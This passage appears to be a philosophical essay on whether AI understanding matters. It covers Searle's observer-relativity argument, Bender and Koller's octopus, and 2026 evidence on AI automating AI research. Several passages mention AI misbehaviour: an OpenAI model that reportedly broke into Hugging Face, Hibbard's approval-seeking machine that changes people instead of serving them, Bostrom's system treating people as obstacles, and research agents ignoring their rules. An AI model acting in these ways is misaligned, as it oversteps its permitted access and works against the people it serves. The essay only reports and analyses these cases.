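Searle later argued that computers don't even compute, except in relation to people. He developed the argument in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He used it again in 2014, when he reviewed two books for The New York Review of Books: one by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, and *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that machines far more intelligent than people could be extremely dangerous.

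The review distinguishes things that exist regardless of what anyone thinks, such as mountains, from things that depend on people's attitudes, such as money. In a passage quoted in *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), Searle says that when he adds 2 + 2, the computation is real and intrinsic. When his pocket calculator does it, the only intrinsic facts are about electrical states, which people interpret as addition. He says the same about machine intelligence. In his view, the chess computer Deep Blue did not literally play chess against Garry Kasparov, because it wasn't conscious of playing.

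In *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, Preston thinks that Searle has an important point but expresses it badly. A chair is still a chair if nobody looks at it or sits on it, and a calculator doesn't stop calculating when everyone leaves the room. But its calculating does depend on a person having decided, at some time, which electrical states would stand for 0 and which for 1.

A simple circuit shows why this matters. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high.

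| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

This circuit is an AND gate if high voltage means 1 and an OR gate if it means 0. The physics is the same either way, so we can't tell from the physics alone which function the circuit computes. Preston argues that nothing in physics, chemistry or biology depends on a person's choice of labels in this way. But he also thinks that once someone has chosen the labels, it is an objective fact that the device computes, just as it is an objective fact that a banknote is money.

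This is probably the best defence of Searle's argument. If the contents of thoughts don't depend on anyone's decision, but computation does, then computation alone can't give a machine thoughts. A functionalist can accept this and say that the mind depends on the pattern of causes in the circuit, which stays the same under either labelling. In *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, White also denies that Searle's premises justify the conclusion that computation is observer-relative.

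Floridi replied to the review in a letter to The New York Review of Books, calling it "astonishingly shallow and misguided". He objected that many things are neither a matter of opinion nor independent of everyone. Whether something is food, for example, depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, but sand isn't food whatever anyone thinks. He said information, such as a train timetable, is relational in the same way. Searle answered that all information depends on conscious minds and that Floridi had exaggerated information's place in reality, but he didn't discuss the food example. In another letter, McGinn (2014) praised Searle for exposing confusions between the two kinds of information.

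### Can a machine without motives be dangerous?

Floridi and Searle agree that computers don't understand anything. Floridi says that they outperform us at more and more tasks despite being "no cleverer than a toaster", and that the pressing problem is what they can achieve in the environments we build for them. Searle drew a more reassuring conclusion. He wrote that superintelligent computers would have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and that the prospect of their rising up and killing us by themselves was therefore not a real danger. His argument is roughly:

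1. Computers are not conscious, so they have no real motives.
2. Without real motives, a machine cannot set out on its own to destroy us.
3. So superintelligent machines acting on their own are not a real danger.

The problem is that "set out on its own" is ambiguous. If it means *intending* to destroy us, then (2) is true provided intentions require real motives, but (3) doesn't follow, because a thing can kill people without intending to. If it means taking a series of steps that would destroy us, without anyone telling it to, then (3) follows from (2), but (1) gives us no reason to believe (2).

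Searle gives examples of what unconscious machines can do. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes him as saying that nobody need care whether a computer is conscious if it can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, and that it is easy to imagine someone programming robots to kill every human they see. So he must think that unconscious machines are dangerous only when a conscious person wants them to be. Levine reads him this way in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*.

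But machines often do things that nobody wanted. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital. In 2012, its faulty code made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. The program had no malice, and the programmers didn't intend the loss. Bostrom worries about a much more capable system that plans well and pursues a badly chosen goal, treating people as obstacles or resources. He says in the book that his concerns don't depend on whether such a machine has "true intentionality". MIRI points out that Searle doesn't mention this passage.

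Hibbard thinks Searle has things backwards when he says that inner processes matter and behaviour doesn't. He argues that the danger comes from behaviour. For example, a machine built to seek people's approval might change the people instead of doing what they wanted. He also expects people competing with one another to be careless about such dangers.

The observer-relativity argument doesn't help Searle here. Suppose the circuit in the table controls a motor that closes a door. The door will close when both inputs are high, whether we call the circuit an AND gate or an OR gate. Likewise, a machine that designs other machines will produce the same designs however we interpret its computations, which is why Chalmers could stipulate that intelligence is a matter of outputs.

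### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predict that a lack of understanding *would* show up in behaviour. They define meaning as the relation between what people say and what they intend to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on the form of language, such as strings of text, cannot learn this relation, because the intentions are not in the text.

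Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders, pretending to be the other. It does well at small talk because it has heard many similar conversations.

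Then the islander invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus can't build anything from them, though she might accept a reply that just congratulates her. Later a bear attacks her, and she asks urgently how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail to help her, because it doesn't know what the words refer to and has never heard a conversation like this one. Searle assumes his room gives perfect answers, so no answer could count against him. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus would give bad answers in new situations, and people can test whether real systems do the same.

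Chat models now give sensible advice about bears. This is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller than it may seem, because the models have read a vast amount of text that includes such advice, while the octopus had heard only two people chatting. A fairer test would use something the text doesn't contain. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) cites research in which the largest models answered questions about physical objects and properties they had never observed. In one study it cites, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed models what "left" meant in a small grid made of text, then tested them on related words such as "right". Smaller models struggled, but the largest often extended the lesson to words it hadn't been shown.

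Othello-GPT's record of a board it had never seen also suggests that form can reveal a lot about the world behind it. If the octopus could reconstruct enough of the islands from the conversations, it might help with some new problems too. But GPT-3.5's trouble with the transparent bag of popcorn is the kind of failure Bender and Koller would expect. They seem too pessimistic about how much a system can learn from text, but right that text can leave out things people find too obvious to mention.

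Bender and Koller's claim covers only systems that learn from form alone. Many recent models learn from pictures and people's ratings as well as text, so they don't test the claim directly. If a model that had also learned from photographs of bears gave good advice, Bender and Koller could say that it had learned more than form.

Someone could also keep the claim about meaning and drop the prediction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that language models can't have those intentions. But they accept that the outputs seem meaningful, and that people can use them to gain true beliefs and even knowledge. On this view, an islander could learn how to fight off the bear from a message that literally meant nothing, so the lack of meaning gives no reason to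 expect a machine to perform badly.

### If it made no difference to performance

Suppose a machine did everything an excellent scientist does, but no part of it understood what it was doing. Its medicines would still cure people. But if it produced a proof that no person could follow, nobody would understand that proof. This would be a loss for people who value understanding for its own sake as well as for its uses. If the machine did understand the proof, at least someone would, even if not a human.

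MIRI points out that learning an AI was conscious wouldn't necessarily change its effects on us, but would give us a reason to care about its welfare. Similarly, you can predict what a bear will do without knowing whether it is conscious, but whether it can suffer affects how you should treat it.

Understanding and consciousness may be separable, however. Searle links them closely, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who reject this link could accept a program that understands without being conscious, or a robot that has a dog's level of consciousness without understanding language. Consciousness seems to matter more for moral standing, since we think it is wrong to hurt a dog even though it can't follow a story.

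If two machines performed equally well and only one was conscious, we couldn't find out which by giving them a longer exam. Searle thought we would have to find out what in the brain causes consciousness, and then whether the machine had the same causal powers. He admitted that nobody yet knew how much of the brain's biochemistry was essential.

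## Would a lack of understanding hold back AI that builds AI?

A lack of understanding can prevent an intelligence explosion only if it makes AI systems worse at AI research. If it does, tests of their research can reveal it.

A sceptic can answer that a lack of understanding does lower performance, but on work that current tests don't measure. Inventing better machines requires choosing which problems to work on, thinking of new explanations, and noticing when an approach has failed. A system might do well on every published test and still be poor at all of these.

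### What the tests leave out

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. But other people had already chosen the question and designed the experiment. In many other tests, the system tries to improve its score on a fixed measure, which a program checks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that an agent can't learn which hypotheses to consider or what evidence would settle a question just by improving a score step by step.

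AI companies and outside researchers largely agree about this gap. Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds too little evidence to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests looking at the companies themselves, including how their researchers spend their time.

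So good scores on current tests don't show that AI systems can do all of AI research. But it doesn't follow that no test could detect the missing ability. A system that chooses bad problems will waste its experiments, and people can see that, although it may take them years.

A system may fail because it lacks understanding in the functional sense, which is a grasp of how the parts of the problem fit together. It may also fail because it is unreliable, or short of computing power, data or time. An unreliable system succeeds on some attempts, and one short of resources improves when it gets more. If a system keeps making the same kind of mistake with resources to spare, missing understanding is a more likely cause.

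### Why machines might get stuck

Several critics think that building AI requires understanding, and each of their arguments implies that AI systems will fail at certain tasks.

The physicist David Deutsch holds that knowledge grows when people guess explanations and criticise them, and that nobody can get an explanation just by extrapolating from data. In a 2012 essay for *Aeon*, he recalled that he had seen thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19, but was not surprised when the years began with 20, because he knew how calendars work. Deutsch believes that some computer program could create explanations as people do, but nobody knows how to write it. If he is right that existing methods don't lead to such a program, AI systems will keep refining known ways of building AI but won't produce a fundamentally new one, and progress will slow as the refinements run out.

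Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make a similar argument in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), using the Wright brothers as an example. In the 1890s, most of the evidence about human flight came from failures, and eminent scientists thought it was impossible or very far off. The brothers had a theory of which problems they had to solve, including lift, propulsion and steering, and they designed experiments to get data that didn't exist yet. Felin and Holweg think a system trained on the writing of the time would have reached the same conclusion as the scientists. This suggests that AI systems doing research will favour ideas the existing evidence supports and give up unusual ones too soon. However, an AI agent that can run its own experiments isn't limited to existing data, so whether the prediction holds depends on how well it chooses them.

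Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that language models lack a "world model" that would let them predict the results of actions and plan ahead. He therefore expects agents based on them to plan badly in unfamiliar situations, however much text they learn from. This weakness may matter less in AI research than in physical work such as plumbing, because an agent can often run a piece of code and see what happens. LeCun is working on a different kind of AI that would learn a world model. If he is right about language models, an intelligence explosion might not happen until such a system exists, but he hasn't given a reason to think it could never happen.

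Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which argues that a singularity is impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument, which in short is:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. Nobody can model a complex system accurately enough to predict and emulate it.
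4. So human-level machine intelligence is impossible, and so is a singularity.

Rapaport rejects (1), because a machine could reach the range of human ability by other methods. He also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith support (3) only by showing that no *known* mathematics is good enough. They compare their claim to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, but they offer no such proof. Perfect models may also be unnecessary, since people drive and hold conversations with incomplete models of the world, and engineers build steam engines without being able to predict everything that happens inside them.

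AI developers are in the same position as the steam engineers. They can't calculate in advance what a large network will do, so they train it and test it, and a machine could do the same. Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to reply appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport answered in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably does reply appropriately.

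In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that we are now in the singularity. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter disagree in *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 2026). They point out that a language model's internal numbers stay fixed after training, so it can't learn from what it does. An OpenAI model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that July was the same model afterwards, and people would have to start another training run to make it smarter. Riemer and Peter add that these models have no body and no goals of their own, and that people and machines aren't advancing along a single scale of intelligence.

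They are right about the individual model, but Good's mechanism only requires it to help build a better successor. Species evolve even though an animal's genes stay much the same throughout its life. People can supply the goal, so the process need not stop if AI lacks motives of the kind Searle described in 2014. An explosion also doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, since Chalmers's argument works for a specific capacity such as programming. The testable part of Riemer and Peter's case is their claim that humans still have to start and direct each round of improvement.

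### Evolution designs without understanding

Evolution is evidence that good design doesn't always require understanding. It produced eyes, wings and brains, though natural selection understands nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compared a termite mound with Gaudí's Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona that looks strikingly similar. Gaudí had plans and reasons for his design, but no termite has any idea of the mound's shape.

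As Chalmers pointed out, evolution produced even human intelligence, but it took billions of years, and an intelligence explosion has to be fast. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (2018) observes that species acquire new mental mechanisms far more slowly than individuals learn, and at much greater risk, because a bad change is usually fatal. It also says that improving an AI system by trying many designs and keeping the best is unrealistic in most cases, because this takes too much time and computing power.

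Whether that is so depends on how many chips each trial needs and for how long. Suppose that one random change in 10,000 improves a training method, while one in ten of an expert's ideas does. If each experiment uses one chip for an hour, a company with 10,000 chips can try 10,000 random changes in an hour and will probably find an improvement. If each experiment uses all the chips for a week, trying 10,000 changes will take about 190 years, while the expert will need about ten weeks.

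Computing power can therefore replace understanding only when experiments are small. Developers can run small experiments first, but these may not reveal improvements that matter in large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found much past progress in AI algorithms helped large models more than small ones.

Language models have learned from a vast record of what people have already tried, so they don't search blindly. Their search falls somewhere between evolution's and the expert's, and evidence from AI companies gives some idea of where.

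### How much of its own development does AI do?

Anthropic publishes an "R&D Automation Index" for its own research and development, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, at level 3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 no person takes part.

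Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By then, more than 90% of the work was at automation level 3 or above, but none that Anthropic measured was at level 5. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anthropic therefore relied on its own model to judge how much Claude had done, though it says it plans to bring in outside evaluators.

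Even if the ratings are right, they don't show how much faster the research goes. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of the time and now take none. If the other tasks still took as long as before, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger gain would require Claude to speed up those other tasks too.

The index also doesn't show why people still supervise Claude. Claude may choose badly, or it may occasionally make mistakes too serious to risk. By June 2026, Claude was producing code so fast that human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That looks like a problem of reliability and people's time, not necessarily of understanding, since engineers who understand their work review each other's code too.

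In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a direct estimate of the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but with a lot of uncertainty.

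In September, Anthropic had reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The two findings are compatible. On Anthropic's own index of tests, progress became 1.9 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the twofold mark.

In informal polls, some employees gave much higher estimates, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a speedup for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

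The estimate has other weaknesses. METR's figures are for tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, is quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) as agreeing that AI is speeding up the company's research, but he says it's hard to tell exactly how much.

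McCandlish also says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Deutsch would expect this. But without the missing evidence, outsiders can't tell whether this is because the AI's ideas are too poor, its work is too unreliable, or the necessary experiments are too expensive.

Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with people's. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and that Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. If this comparison is fair, Claude is getting better at making individual decisions. But a research project requires many such decisions, and a bad one early on can undermine the later ones.

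### Six days on an open question

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

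The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who had predicted how the engineering would go expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the researchers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the results were poor. In the project on changing data, the agent tried a few statistics, found that none worked, and argued that nothing inside the model would help. The reviewer called this "proof by example". Kirgis and colleagues sort the failures into five kinds, and the table adds a possible cause for each.

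| Failure | What the agents did | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Judging what good research requires | drew broad conclusions from small, unsuitable data sets | missing understanding |
| Solving problems creatively | answered criticism by adding caveats and making narrower claims | missing understanding |
| Backtracking | never restarted a project, though they had the tools to | missing understanding, or a habit of carrying on |
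| Managing resources | left more than half the model budget unspent | a poor sense of how much they could do in the time |
| Following instructions | ignored rules about exploration and exceeded page limits | unreliable memory over a long task |

Giving up a promising idea after a weak test is close to what Felin and Holweg's argument predicts. The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and the reviews included many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the reviews listed serious and minor faults together, and the agents treated them as equally important. A researcher who saw how the parts of a draft's argument depended on one another would have known which faults were fatal.

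The agents had money and time left, so a shortage of resources doesn't explain most of these failures. Reasoning effort did make a difference, as earlier trial runs with the model's reasoning switched off had the same faults and produced worse writing. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its whole budget in just over two days, which partly explains why its experiments were too small. Most of its other failures were similar to those in the original runs.

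Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged badly or stuck to their first conclusions. The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and they disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway AI improvement is near. They didn't give human researchers who were new to the question the same six days, so we can't tell how many would have failed too.

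It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. If companies can make most of that progress by improving well-defined scores, agents like these could speed it up a lot even if they can't write a good conference paper.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can often check an answer without judging how the machine found it. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

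A Lean proof removes most of the doubt about whether a theorem follows, though someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. If mathematicians find errors in the manuscripts without Lean proofs, the cause may be unreliability, since a model can prove one theorem correctly and still make a mistake in the next. For now, the main shortage is of experts' time to read those manuscripts.

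The manuscripts count against the idea that machines without real understanding can only repeat their training data. They are weaker evidence about Deutsch's claim, because a proof can show that a theorem is true without giving anyone a new explanation. AI research also has nothing like Lean to confirm that a new training idea will work in a much larger model, so someone has to train the larger model to find out.

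### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself, without more people or computing power. They measure the capability of AI models with an index that combines many benchmarks. Their model follows the effect of better algorithms around a loop:

- if algorithms become 1% more efficient, the next AI model gains about 0.065 points on the index;
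- each point makes AI research more productive by some percentage, *p*;
- 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.

A 1% gain therefore leads to a further gain of about 0.065 × *p* per cent. The process sustains itself if the further gain is more than 1%, so *p* has to be above about 15.

To estimate *p*, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models 16 points apart. When the older one came out in early 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. The first 1% gain would lead to another of about 0.6%, then one of about 0.35%, with later gains shrinking toward zero.

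The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But Cunningham and colleagues think that the return on each point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's finding that progress has sped up is consistent with their estimate, because the loop can add to progress without being strong enough to sustain itself.

A self-improvement loop can be weak for reasons other than missing understanding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates how much a better AI helps research, how much harder further improvement becomes, and how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. Poor understanding would reduce how much the AI helps. Further improvement would get harder even for a machine that understood everything, as Thorstad argued about chips, and the delay depends partly on how long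 it takes to train a model. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% figure doesn't separate these causes. They list a lack of research "taste" as one possible bottleneck, along with shortages of data and of computing power for experiments.

They also describe how progress could speed up for a while and then stall. If AI can improve only one of two processes used to train a model, the other becomes a bottleneck, as in Thorstad's example. A lack of understanding could cause such a stall if people can quickly check ideas for one process, but the other requires the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked.

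But the abilities that speed up AI research may be fairly narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than in work that depends on taste or vision. Such a gap would be what Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. Even so, a narrow system optimizing only for its scores might discover, for instance, an algorithm that learns from very little data. Systems built with that algorithm might be good at much more than improving scores.
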